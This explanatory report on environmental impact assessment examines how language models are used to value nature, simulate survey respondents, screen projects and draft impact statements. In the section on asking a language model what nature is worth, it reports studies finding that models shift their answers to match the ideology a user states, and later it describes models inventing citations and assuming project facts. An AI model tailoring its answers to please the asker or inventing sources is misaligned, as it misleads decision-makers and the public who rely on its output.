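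The data also leave people out. More than half of the studies used Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and 83 per cent relied on a single platform, although several researchers have shown that combining platforms reduces bias. China accounts for 43 of the studies and the United States for 20, while Africa and Oceania have few for their size. Researchers most often assessed physical recreation, scenery and cultural heritage. They least often assessed existence and bequest values, which are the values people place on a species' survival and on leaving it to later generations. Photographs seldom show these values.

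Weekend hikers on a moor might post 900 pictures from the summit in a year, while villagers post six from the chapel walk. A map of the posts would show the summit as the moor's cultural centre. Collecting ten times as many posts would make the map more precise but no more representative, because it would still leave out the farmers who work there every day and the villagers who would think it wrong to take pictures at a ceremony. The map is still useful because hikers from the city rarely attend planning meetings, and their photographs record where they actually go. An assessor can use the map to identify the busy places and ask local people about the places with no pictures.

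### Values borrowed from other places

Most projects have neither the time nor the money for a new valuation survey, so assessors borrow a figure from a place already studied. Economists call this benefit transfer. The assessor may copy the figure, adjust it for known differences, or fit a model to many earlier studies and use it to predict the value of a new site. Machine learning suits the last approach because it can combine dozens of features, such as habitat, population and distance to the nearest town. However, the model may predict badly for places unlike those in the studies used to train it.

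Income is the adjustment that causes most argument. A common formula is

V_new = V_old × (Y_new / Y_old)^e

where V is what a household would pay, Y is average income, and e, the income elasticity, is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Suppose households with an income of £40,000 would pay £40 a year to protect a spring, and the assessor wants a figure for a valley where the average is £20,000. With e = 1 the formula gives £20, and with e = 0.5 it gives about £28. If the assessor makes no adjustment (e = 0), the figure stays at £40.

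*Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital* estimates e from 861 pairs of income and willingness to pay, taken from more than 400 studies around the world. A good estimate helps predict what households in the poorer valley would say they could pay, but a public authority still has to decide whether it should use that prediction. If e = 1, the loss of a spring counts half as much when the people who drink from it earn half as much. The authority can offset this by giving more weight to poorer households, but then it has to choose the weights.

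Relational values are the least reliable to transfer from one site to another. A recreation value from another moor may be a reasonable guess for hikers who would be content with either. But the training studies contain nothing equivalent to the villagers' attachment to this chapel, so a model that gives a figure for it has probably averaged the values of other old buildings.

### Asking a language model what nature is worth

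If an assessor asked an LLM how much the curlews matter, the answer would depend on the text the model learned from, how its developer trained it afterwards, and who appeared to be asking.

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) put 17 questions from a German government survey to 31 AI models. The survey, which 2,552 people answered in 2024, asks, for example, whether they worry about the environmental conditions they are leaving to future generations. Seven of the questions measure emotional concern and ten measure how people think about the environment, with each set scored from 0 to 10. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. The difference is moderate, since 22 of the 31 models scored within one standard deviation of the German average, as do about two-thirds of the population.

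The researchers then told three of the models who was asking, with statements such as "I am a CFO". Across six professional roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved an average distance of 1.9 points from their usual position on a chart of the two scales, compared with 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. These are large shifts, given that the usual scores of all 31 models lie between about 6 and 10. Kunkel and colleagues conclude that models mirror the ideology a user states. The company's finance director and a volunteer for a bird charity could therefore ask the same model about the same moor and each get an answer that supports their side. Three models are too few to show how common this is, but GPT-5.2's smaller shift suggests that developers can reduce it.

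The prompt can also change how much a model appears willing to pay for something. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between travel options and calculated the willingness to pay implied by those choices. It rose when the prompt described a business traveller or included expensive past choices, and fell when it described a student or included cheap ones. This is sensible in a travel assistant, but in a public valuation it means that whoever writes the prompt can change the price.

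Green attitudes do not reliably lead to green choices. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people choosing a flight picked the most eco-friendly one 28 per cent of the time. Llama 3 and Claude 3 picked it about half the time, but four other models did so in 17 per cent of cases or fewer. These models are old, but Kunkel and colleagues found a related mismatch in newer ones when they asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. Most of the answers lay between 50 and 200 euros, well under the 300 euros that the German Environment Agency calculates for the damage. For whole ecosystems, a model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions. The researchers warn against reading much into these prices.

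Choice experiments are a better test because each answer involves giving something up. In *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, Jaung summarizes a study accepted by the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*. Jaung collected choice experiments from 21 countries on goods such as forests, clean air and wildlife habitat, then gave the same choices to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models placed a higher money value on nature than people did, above all for existence and bequest values, and the gap was widest in Western countries. The models also differed from one another. The summary doesn't give the size of these gaps, and all three models date from 2024.

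### How to test an answer that has no key

There is no record of a clean river's true value, so nobody can check whether an LLM's valuation is right. Economists have the same problem with human respondents and instead check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Fewer people should vote for a policy as its cost rises. A larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains, which economists check with a scope test. Richer households should be willing to pay more.

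Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these checks to six models. Using a published survey on water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers, they asked each model to advise a family of four with a given income whether to vote yes or no on a policy that would cost the family between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. Each model answered ten times for every combination of nine policies, ten prices and three incomes, which gave 16,200 recommendations in total.

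In the first round of 600 votes, Claude Haiku 4.5 always recommended a yes vote for a family earning $75,000, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini recommended yes in 87 per cent of cases at that price. But when Alexander and Kling asked Haiku in a separate round for the most a family with a higher income should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Price affected the answers of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a distant river but hardly affected them for the family's own river. In five of eight comparisons, these two models gave a whole region a lower value than the local area it contained.

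The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every check that Alexander and Kling could score. But Sonnet 5's values were about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's were about six times. For a policy that would bring all local waters to at least the second-best of six levels, people would pay $492 a year on average, while Sonnet 5's votes implied $1,808. The models' values also rose with income much faster than people's usually do.

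Alexander and Kling asked the models for advice, not to imitate the public, so a higher figure is not necessarily a mistake. Perhaps a family should pay more for clean water than most families say they would. But a cost-benefit analysis that used the models' figures to measure public preferences would overstate the public's willingness to pay several times over. The tests also don't show whether a model weighs each case or applies a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so they cannot rule out that the wording or order of the options affected the votes. They plan to run the survey with the order reversed.

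Alexander and Kling could tell that cost did not affect Claude Haiku 4.5's answers only because they asked it the same question at ten different prices. At a single price, the answer would have been yes, which would not have revealed the problem. An assessor who uses an LLM to value anything should run at least this test.

### Language models in place of respondents

Researchers can also give the model a profile, such as a 62-year-old farmer on a low income, and have it predict that person's answer. Repeating this for a thousand profiles produces a simulated survey at almost no cost. Early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes one in which GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real American voters, produced answers that correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94.

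The largest recent test on environmental questions is less encouraging. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, gave three models the profiles of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes. The models estimated national averages for belief in climate change well, with a mean error of less than one point out of 100. Their mean error on support for climate policy ranged from under one point to nearly nine. They were much less accurate about what people did for the environment, where the averages were off by 8 to 14 points and the typical error for an individual was over 40.

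The models also made people too consistent and too alike, and both errors matter for valuation. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in GPT's simulation. For every model and every question, the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. The original experiment had tested 11 messages meant to change people's minds, and the models' estimates of their effects were off by about nine points on average, compared with about four for simple statistical regression. Li and Ji used small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so current ones may well do better. In two other datasets, they again found that a good match on averages did not guarantee a good estimate of change.

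Simulated answers that vary too little can distort a valuation even when the typical answer is right. Suppose 90 of 100 villagers would pay £10 a year to keep the chapel walk and the other ten would pay £500. The average is £59. A simulation in which everybody would pay about £10 is right about 90 of the villagers but leaves out five-sixths of the value. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, found the same uniformity when they gave investor surveys to LLMs. The models strongly and consistently favoured companies with good environmental and social records, while human investors' views varied.

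*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared the choices of GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans when asked which of two lives, described in short stories, they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by always choosing the life that most people prefer. If 70 per cent of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time, while two random people agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The result therefore supports using an LLM to predict what most people want, but it provides an authority with little information about the minority who would lose most.

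The case is weaker for smaller and less typical groups. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites marketing research in which accuracy fell as the target group narrowed, and in which estimates of willingness to pay from models without specific training were often inaccurate or had the wrong sign. Training a model on real choices about the same kind of product corrected the sign and the rough size. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) reports that adding detailed information about people, beyond their age and income, improved predictions of what they would accept for giving up various goods, but accuracy still varied by good and by group. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared an LLM's moral judgments with international surveys and found the closest match in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. By contrast, Jaung found that the gap on the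 value of nature was widest in Western countries, so a good match on one subject does not reliably predict a good match on another.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* recommends using human evidence about the specific target to decide whether to trust, correct or abandon simulated answers. This can save money in a national survey, because a few hundred real interviews can calibrate thousands of simulated ones. But it saves nothing in a village of 200 people, because the assessor would have to interview a good share of the villagers to check the simulation, and could then use their answers instead.

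### How weights change the ranking

Suppose the assessor has done all this well and now compares two plans for the moor. Option A has all thirty turbines. Option B has fewer, and keeps them away from the chapel. Each plan has a score from 0 to 1 on carbon, water and cultural use, and the total is a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × water + w₃ × cultural use

The weights add up to 1.

| | Carbon | Water | Cultural use | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
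|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Option B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

With the same scores on each criterion, A wins by 0.68 to 0.52 when carbon gets most of the weight, but B wins by 0.68 to 0.40 when cultural use does.

More data can make the scores more accurate. A better wind survey might lower A's carbon score from 0.9 to 0.85, and a count of walkers might raise its cultural score. But no measurement of the moor shows that carbon should get 0.6 of the weight, because the weight expresses how much of one thing somebody is willing to give up for another. The choice of weights is therefore a value-contested question.

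A survey could usefully show what weights people would choose, and the authority could average them, but it would have to decide whose answers to count. That is a governance-sensitive question, and the answer can determine which option wins. If 10,000 electricity customers in the city put 0.6 on carbon and 200 villagers put 0.6 on cultural use, the average is almost the same as the city's view and A wins. If only the people who would lose the walk are counted, B wins. Deriving the weights from willingness to pay raises the same question and also gives richer people more influence.

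The assessor also chooses the ends of each scale. A score of 0.9 on carbon means 90 per cent of the way from the worst case she picked to the best. If she redefines the best case as a wind farm twice as productive, the carbon scores halve to 0.45 and 0.2. With the weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A now beats B by only 0.41 to 0.40, although neither the plans nor the weights have changed. A weight means little until people know what the ends of the scale stand for, so an authority has to explain the scales before it asks the public about weights.

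### People who refuse the trade-off

Some villagers would reject any set of weights that lets enough carbon make up for the loss of the walk. People raise the same objection in valuation surveys. A respondent may write that no sum would compensate her, or answer zero because she objects to the question. Analysts call these protest answers and often remove them before calculating an average. If 30 of 100 villagers protest and the other 70 name £20 on average, analysts who remove the protest answers will value the walk at £20 per villager, and may have excluded the people who care about it most.

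People refuse for different reasons. One villager may believe she owes the people buried at the chapel a duty that no payment to her could discharge. For another, putting a price on the walk would damage the relationship it expresses. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone willing to exchange a friend for money does not really understand friendship. A third may be willing to compare plans but deny that the company has any right to buy this one. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken a century earlier. The Sioux nations have refused the money because they want the land back.

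Economists reply that refusing to name a price does not remove the trade-off. If the council gives up four turbines to keep the chapel path, it accepts a loss of electricity, and anyone can work out the price this implies for the walk. But that price reflects the council's decision and does not show that the villagers would have accepted that sum, or any sum, to lose the walk. If one resident refuses to lose the walk and another finds any delay in cutting emissions just as unacceptable, no plan will satisfy both, and the council must overrule one of them.

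An assessment can represent a refusal as a limit instead of a weight. If the authority excludes every plan that scores below 0.3 on cultural use, A drops out whatever the weights are. Somebody has to set that limit, as with the cut-off for wetland, but it at least preserves what the villagers said. Simulated surveys can easily lose it. Alexander and Kling required every answer to end in yes or no, and Kunkel and colleagues forced answers into simple formats without explanations. These rules suited their experiments, but a consultant who used them to value the walk would never find a protest, because the answers could not express one.

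### Where AI can help with values

The best argument for AI here is that human assessors already neglect a great deal. They favour what has a market price, and they rarely consult. A model whose output includes existence values, or that processes 25,000 posts no official would have read, could broaden what an assessment considers.

Felix et al. (2026) tested a version of this idea. They trained one AI assistant on ecological data about an estuary to advocate for nature, and built another with a human-centred view. Participants used one or the other while choosing a site for an imaginary university campus. The nature-centred assistant did not significantly change which sites people chose, but it led them to reflect more on the environment when they explained their choices. This is a modest gain for an assessment, but arguably the right kind, because the assistant raised a consideration and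 left people to decide how much it mattered.

An LLM's suggestions depend on what people have written down. Asked what might be at stake on an upland moor, it will probably mention peat, curlews, grazing and walkers, because thousands of reports do. It will not mention the chapel walk unless someone has written about it. Kunkel and colleagues note that models often lack informal, undigitised and Indigenous knowledge. To check how serious this gap is, an assessor could have an LLM list what might be at stake before the first public meeting, then compare the list with what the villagers raise. The list is still useful for catching things that both the consultants and the villagers forgot. If a model assigns the curlews a high value, that is a reason to ask people about them, but it is not evidence of what people think.

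Software is better suited to showing how far a ranking depends on the weights. If the weight on water stays at 0.2 and the weight on carbon is w, cultural use gets the remaining 0.8 − w. Option A then scores 0.7w + 0.26 and option B scores 0.76 − 0.4w. The scores are equal when w is about 0.45, so A wins if carbon deserves more weight than that and B wins if it deserves less. Residents can debate that threshold more easily than a finished ranking. A resident who would put carbon anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 doesn't need to choose an exact weight, because A wins throughout that range.

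A program can also try every possible combination of the three weights. Plan A wins in about 38 per cent of them and plan B in about 62 per cent, so the result depends on the weights. A consultant who reports a single ranking can hide this. It would still be wrong to report a 62 per cent case for B, because the count treats every combination as equally reasonable, including those that ignore carbon altogether, and that is a value judgment too.

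A spreadsheet is enough to compare two plans. For several hundred turbine layouts with eight or ten effects, optimisation software can find the layouts that rank first under some reasonable set of weights and set the others aside. It can also work without the price that the villagers refuse to put on the chapel walk, by treating the walk's preservation as a fixed condition. The software finds the best layout that keeps the walk intact and compares its electricity output with that of the best layout overall. If the difference is 4 per cent, the council knows how much electricity it would give up to keep the walk.

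## Screening projects, drafting reports and judging significance

Officials screen a project by comparing its description with a legal list, and consultants draft chapters by condensing survey reports. Judging whether an effect is significant means comparing a prediction with some standard. LLMs can contribute to all three tasks, but their mistakes are much easier to detect in screening and drafting than in judging significance.

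### How the software handles the three tasks

An LLM's training is an unreliable source for a particular country's rules or a particular site's facts, so the user supplies the relevant documents. If they are too long for the model to handle at once, the software uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage, along with the user's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the LLM the question and the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) found that models answered questions about US impact statements substantially better with RAG than with the whole document.

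Retrieval also creates a new risk, because a search can miss relevant passages that use different words. If the survey of the moor calls the village spring "discharge point 4", a search for "drinking water" may not find it. The LLM will then write a fluent chapter on water that leaves out the village's supply.

| Task | What the user supplies | What the software retrieves | What the LLM writes | A typical error |
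|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | A description of the project | Legal categories and their thresholds | The categories that apply, with reasons | The description omits a length or volume, and the LLM assumes one |
| Drafting | Instructions, survey reports and maps | Passages and figures on the topic | A chapter with references | The LLM attaches a correct figure to the wrong place |
| Judging significance | A predicted effect and what it would affect | Guidance, standards and earlier decisions | A grade with a justification | The LLM adopts the standard of an earlier decision that nobody has re-examined |

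### A test of screening in South Africa

South African law makes screening unusually easy to test. One legal notice lists 67 smaller activities that need a basic assessment, and a second lists 29 larger ones that need a full EIA. A project often triggers several of these. Building a dam with a 15-metre wall, for example, may count as storing water, filling in a watercourse, clearing native vegetation and building a high dam wall. The developer needs authorisation for each activity, so missing one can make the project unlawful even if the rest of the assessment is sound.

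Cilliers, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-assisted EIA screening*, built a screening tool from a customised ChatGPT and loaded it with these two notices. They left out a third because it depends on maps. They gave the tool the project descriptions of 20 assessments from 2018 and 2019, and compared its answers with the 87 activities in the final reports. After each of the first two rounds, they rewrote the instructions and tested the tool again on the same 20 projects.

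The first version found 53 per cent of the activities and the second found 59 per cent. Cilliers and colleagues report about 79 per cent for the third, but their case-by-case results add up to 67 of 87, or 77 per cent. They call the first result "random at best". That is too harsh, because a tool that picked at random from 96 activities would seldom find the right ones.

The third version found every activity in only nine of the 20 projects. It did worst on four large developments that mixed housing with other uses, where it found 13 of 24 activities. But it recognised 13 of the 14 projects that needed a full EIA, finding in each at least one activity that required one. The exception was a wind farm, where it missed the only activity that made a full EIA necessary, although both earlier versions had found it.

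In 11 of the projects, the tool also listed activities that did not apply, and the accuracy figures do not count these errors. In one case it treated transformer oil as a dangerous good, although national standards at the time did not classify it as one. In the other ten it assumed facts about the project, such as the length of a sewage pipe, despite instructions not to speculate. Cilliers and colleagues suggest telling the tool to ask for missing details instead. A single accuracy score is a poor summary of the risk because wrongly listing an activity wastes some of an official's time, whereas missing one can expose the developer to prosecution.

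The 79 per cent figure probably overstates how well the third version would do on new projects, because its instructions include reminders about activities that earlier versions had missed in these same 20 projects, such as an entry for mining waste. On the other hand, the tool had only a short description of each project, while the people who did the original screening would usually have had technical reports as well. Newer models might also do better. Cilliers and colleagues stopped refining the tool when they judged that further work would take longer than screening projects by hand. The instructions also refer to individual entries in the notices, so they would need a complete revision whenever the law changed.

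The comparison assumes that the original human decisions were correct, but two lists in the paper differ on which activities two of the projects triggered. The test also used lists with fairly explicit thresholds. Where an authority examines projects case by case, it has to judge whether, for example, a wind farm on a particular moor is likely to have significant effects. That question can't be answered from a list, so the South African results provide little evidence of how an LLM would handle it.

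### Drafting sections of an impact statement

The most detailed test of drafting comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 drafting tasks based on published impact statements from 19 government agencies. Nineteen experts who had written such statements prepared the tasks.

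For each task, an expert chose part of a published statement, listed the documents it drew on (six on average) and wrote instructions for a new draft. One task was to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The instructions required five paragraphs and specified what the second should cover, including geology, vegetation and night-time lights. The expert had therefore already decided what mattered and which sources to use.

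Acharya and colleagues tested three coding agents, which are LLM-based programs that can open and search files and revise their own work over many steps. The agents were Codex CLI with GPT-5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, the same models also wrote drafts from retrieved passages without working as agents. Each system produced five drafts per task. The three models then scored every draft five times on a scale of 1 to 5, using the expert's criteria and the published section. A score of 2 means an incomplete draft with several factual errors, 3 a partly correct one, and 4 a mostly correct one with minor omissions.

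| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 |

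The agents did much better than the same models with retrieval alone, but every system scored much lower for accuracy than for clarity. GPT-5 with retrieval, for example, scored 4.11 for clarity and 1.90 for accuracy. An official who assumed that a clearly written draft was accurate would therefore often be wrong.

Experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks, giving Claude Code 4.10, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19. These scores overstate the agents' typical performance, because the experts saw only the draft that the LLM judges had rated highest of each agent's five. Unlike the experts, the LLM judges ranked Codex CLI above Gemini CLI. An LLM judge's score differed from the expert's by 0.5 to 0.9 points on average, depending on the judge and the agent. The LLM judges are therefore accurate enough to detect a large gap between two systems, but not to decide whether a particular chapter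 is fit to publish.

The experts found figures in the wrong place, incorrect citations and generic language that could describe almost any site. Fixing some of Codex CLI's drafts would take more work than writing the section from scratch. Claude Code's drafts were often too long, which matters because NEPA documents have page limits. But in several cases, experts judged its draft at least as good as the published section.

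The agents did best on straightforward descriptions, such as those of air quality. Experts found that quality varied more in sections that required analysis or combined many data sources. Yet the LLM judges' scores were no lower for tasks that the experts had rated as harder for people to write. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks may have given the agents clearer structure and more context. If so, an agent's success on a difficult chapter depends partly on how much of the thinking a person already did when writing the instructions.

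The choice of tasks also limits what the scores can show. About half of the 102 tasks describe existing conditions, and only seven concern a project's purpose, its alternatives or ways to reduce its harm. Acharya and colleagues included few of these because they depend heavily on what the agency and the applicant want. But a council would need those parts of a report to learn whether a smaller wind farm was possible. The agents could also have drawn on the finished statements, which were public, because they were able to search the web.

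OpenAI (2026) reports that the experts saw potential savings of one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 per cent of drafting time, but does not explain how they arrived at this figure. OpenAI sells the technology, but the ranking is more credible because its own agent did not come first. OpenAI also expects approval times for federal projects to fall from months to weeks. A 15 per cent saving in drafting time could not achieve that, and faster writing does not shorten a survey that has to wait for the breeding season.

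Neither PNNL nor OpenAI appears to have published scores for newer models. Acharya and colleagues note that all three companies have released more capable models since the tests, and that these might produce different results. The scores therefore show what agents could do with models from 2025. OpenAI also points out that a model may not mention that its sources are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date unless someone has told it to look for such problems. A better model may not remove this limit.

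### Invented references

An LLM can invent a reference the same way it produces any other false statement. It has learned what references look like, so it can combine a real ecologist's name with a plausible title and year. There appears to be no public record of this happening in an environmental assessment, but cases may have gone unnoticed because probably few readers look up an assessment's sources.

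Consultants have made this mistake in other government work. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte used an AI system to help write a 237-page report on welfare for the Australian government. A researcher noticed that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and said the changes did not affect its findings. If so, the findings did not depend on the invented sources, whereas a collision estimate for curlews depends heavily on the source of its avoidance rate.

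Fabricated references have become more common in medical research. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, which found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and about 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. The auditors suspect LLMs but do not rule out other causes, such as businesses that sell fake papers. The rate is still low, but the fabricated references usually fitted the topic and named real researchers, so a reader could not spot them by their appearance.

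The auditors detected the nonexistent sources by searching for each title in four large databases. This would work less well for an environmental assessment, because assessments often rely on unpublished bird surveys and consultants' reports that no database contains. A planning authority could instead require the developer to supply a copy of every source and the page that supports each important figure. This would also expose the more ordinary error of citing a real source that does not support the claim. *Natural language processing in impact assessment* (2026) argues that whoever uses the AI is responsible for the quality of the result, so it is reasonable for the developer to bear the cost of supplying this evidence.

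### Taking significance apart

Judging significance involves some questions that can be settled with evidence and others that cannot. Most assessors grade the size of an effect and the sensitivity of whatever it affects, then combine the two grades using a rule.

The size of an effect is mainly a prediction. Twenty pairs of curlews live on the moor, so four deaths a year are a tenth of the 40 adults. If the young birds otherwise just replace the adults that die, no curlews arrive from elsewhere and the turbines kill a tenth of the remaining adults each year, the number left after t years is

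40 × 0.9^t

After seven years about 19 adults remain. If the turbines kill only a twentieth each year, it takes about 14 years to reach the same point. Ecologists can dispute these assumptions and test them against later counts. But the assessor's choice to measure the loss against this moor rather than the national population is not a prediction, so counts cannot test it.

Sensitivity involves more of a mix of facts and values. How fast curlews breed and whether they can nest elsewhere are factual questions. Whether a species deserves special care because it is rare, or because people are fond of it, depends on what people value. The chapel walk is harder to grade. It gets a low grade if the assessor goes by the number of visitors or by official heritage status, because only the villagers use it and no agency has listed the ruin. It gets the highest grade if she asks whether anything could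 replace it.

The rule for combining size and sensitivity is a judgment about acceptability. In the table below, an assessor grades each from 1 to 3. Under the first rule, she multiplies the grades and calls the effect significant if the result is 4 or more. Under the second, she calls it significant if either grade is 3.

| Effect on the moor | Size | Sensitivity | Multiply the grades | Look for a 3 |
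|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of curlews | 2 | 3 | 6, significant | Significant |
| Loss of grazing | 2 | 2 | 4, significant | Not significant |
| Loss of the chapel walk | 3 | 1 | 3, not significant | Significant |

The two rules give the same answer for the curlews but opposite answers for the grazing and the walk. The first gives weight to moderate effects on moderately sensitive things, and the second protects anything that faces complete loss. No survey of the moor could show which rule is correct, although both look equally technical. Multiplication also makes the result look more precise than it is, because a grade of 3 does not mean three times as much as a grade of 1.

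The law sometimes already sets how much of an effect people must accept. A limit on noise at the nearest house, for example, was decided in public, and software can compare the predicted noise with it. AI is useful here because only the prediction still has to be made. Where there is no limit, an LLM's grade of "minor" combines a prediction of the effect with a judgment that people should accept it.

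An authority can ask for the prediction of an effect separately from the judgement of whether it is significant. For a wind farm on a moor, a consultant could use AI to estimate the chance that curlews disappear from it within 25 years, with and without the turbines. If the turbines raise the chance from 10 to 30 per cent, the authority still has to decide whether that is too much. Readers can then see that the authority made this decision, which would be hidden if the report only called the effect "minor".

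### Learning from past decisions

An LLM needs a standard for deciding that an effect is minor. If nobody gives it one, it will use patterns from its training text or from earlier assessments that the software retrieves. The supply of earlier assessments is growing. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes NEPATEC, the laboratory's collection of NEPA documents, which covers more than 50 years. The release gives NEPATEC's size as more than 120,000 documents in one passage and more than 140,000 in another. Officials can search the collection in plain language, which makes precedents far easier to find than when agencies kept their files separately.

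Precedents are useful for many things, such as learning which problems other wind farms had with peat. But a model trained to predict past judgments learns to repeat them, and the arithmetic of training shows why. Suppose that in 100 earlier cases a project closed a little-used path, and authorities called the loss significant in a share f of them. The model gives the next such case a probability q of being significant. A standard training method penalises the model by an average of

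−f × ln(q) − (1 − f) × ln(1 − q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is smallest when its slope is zero, which means

f / q = (1 − f) / (1 − q), and therefore q = f

If authorities called the loss of the path significant in ten of the 100 cases, the best possible model gives a probability of 0.1 and will normally grade the loss as not significant. More data and a larger model bring the predicted probability closer to the rate at which authorities called such losses significant, but they don't show whether authorities were right to give paths so little weight.

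Past decisions are a particularly doubtful guide when standards have changed. Assessors in the 1980s rarely counted a project's carbon emissions, so a model trained on their reports would learn to give emissions little weight. Because follow-up is rare, the records also include many effects that assessors judged insignificant but nobody later measured. Developers could update the model's standard by giving recent cases more weight or writing current law into its instructions, but someone would still have to choose the new standard.

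The tests of screening and drafting are both limited because they judge AI against past human work. Cilliers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the original human decision. DraftNEPABench used the published section as the model answer, although the experts were told to accept newer information. An agent could therefore have lost points for finding a serious effect that the original had missed. A high score on such a test is good evidence that AI can reproduce current practice, which is an advantage only where current practice is sound.

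### How reliable are human assessors?

Current practice has serious weaknesses. In 1999 Andrew Cherrill and Colin McClean compared habitat maps of the same upland site in northern England, which six ecologists had made independently using a standard survey method. On average, pairs of maps agreed on only about a quarter of the area. If trained people disagree this much about which habitats are there, they will also disagree about how much of each a road would destroy. The study did not measure how far assessors disagree about significance when they accept the same map.

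Judging significance leaves even more room for discretion. In 2018, Cathryn Clarke Murray and colleagues examined ten environmental assessments from British Columbia. Findings of significant harm were extremely rare, and assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10 per cent of the things they assessed. Whenever a predicted effect exceeded a threshold, assessors found a reason to call it insignificant. Some of those reasons may have been good, since a threshold can be too strict for a particular site. But if assessors had judged each case only on its merits, they would probably have found at least some of these effects significant.

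Money is one possible explanation, because developers usually choose and pay the consultants, and a consultant who often finds significant harm may get less work. Ten assessments cannot show that this incentive caused the results in British Columbia, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence about it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured pollution from industrial plants. When each plant hired its own auditor, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent checks found that 59 per cent did.

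For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not isolate the effect of payment. Auditing also differs from EIA, because auditors measure existing pollution while an EIA predicts future effects. But a wrong prediction is harder to expose than a wrong measurement, so the incentive to please the client could do at least as much damage in an EIA.

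Software would apply one standard to every project, which could reduce disagreement among consultants but would not correct for their conflicts of interest. A model trained on many consultants' grades could remove most of the random variation around a reasonable standard. But if the consultants share a tendency to favour developers, the model will learn that tendency and apply it more consistently than any of them did. A model trained on the ten British Columbian assessments, for example, would learn to explain away every exceeded threshold.

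Even the promised consistency depends on who operates the software. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can change its answers. Acharya and colleagues had each agent write five drafts and gave experts the best one. A consultant could also request five gradings and submit the one most favourable to the client. An authority that accepts AI gradings should therefore run the software itself, with a fixed version and fixed instructions, or demand a record of every run.

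### Helping regulators check developers' claims

The authority may have a better use for AI. A small planning office might have one ecologist and a few weeks to examine a 2,000-page report that the company's consultants took two years to write. Many of the checks are tedious but have a right answer. An LLM with a calculator could recompute the collision estimate, compare the number of bird flights in the summary with the number in the appendix, and list every effect that scoping required but the report omits. It could also find each claim that an effect is "negligible" and show the evidence given for it.

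This arrangement is useful even though the LLM makes mistakes. If it reports a discrepancy that does not exist, the ecologist loses a few minutes checking the appendix. If it misses a real one, she is no worse off than before, provided that she reads as carefully as she would have without it. People do not always do so, a problem known as automation bias. The authority still judges whether the effect is significant, because the LLM only points to evidence.

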